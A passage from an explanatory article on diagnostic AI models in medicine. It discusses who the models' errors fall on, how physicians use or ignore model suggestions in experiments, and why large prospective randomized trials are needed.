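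Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the study does not show for whom the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among older people, patients who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. This is an important question, but 76 patients were too few to answer it. o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 of them at triage, and splitting those errors among several groups would have produced mostly noise.

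### Would a doctor with the model do better?

Xing also suspects that doctors defer to AI without realizing it. That would fit the results of the experiment on managing patients' care, in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored 41%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone (42%) and better than physicians without it (34%).

The six unpublished diagnostic cases suggest that physicians may make too little use of a model's correct answers. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians who used it scored only 76%, barely above the 74% scored by physicians with conventional resources. Doctors using AMIE also left some of its correct suggestions off their lists of possible diagnoses.

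These results mean that nobody can predict how well a doctor will do with a model from the model's score alone. Doctors got the model's full benefit in one experiment and almost none in another. o1-preview's 88.6% could lead to a large benefit or a very small one, depending on when doctors see its list and whether they can tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, called the *Science* study a sign of how much the technology had improved. In comments carried by TechSpot, he said the open question is "how the heck do you introduce it into clinical workflows" so that care gets better.

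### Tests with current patients

Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which follow patients from the start instead of using old records. Microsoft has arranged a study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, the same hospital as in the o1 experiment. In October, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) described the study as planned, while 박 reported that work on it had begun, with real patients in the emergency room and elsewhere in the hospital.

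According to Begeek, the study will compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors. That would show how accurate the system is on current patients, but not whether they benefit from its use. To test whether patients benefit, researchers would have to give only some doctors access to the system, preferably chosen at random, and then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

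Such a trial has to be far larger than the tests so far. Suppose doctors miss or delay an important diagnosis in 10% of patients, and a model's suggestions would reduce this to 7%. Researchers would need about 1,350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would also have to count the extra scans, biopsies and false alarms.
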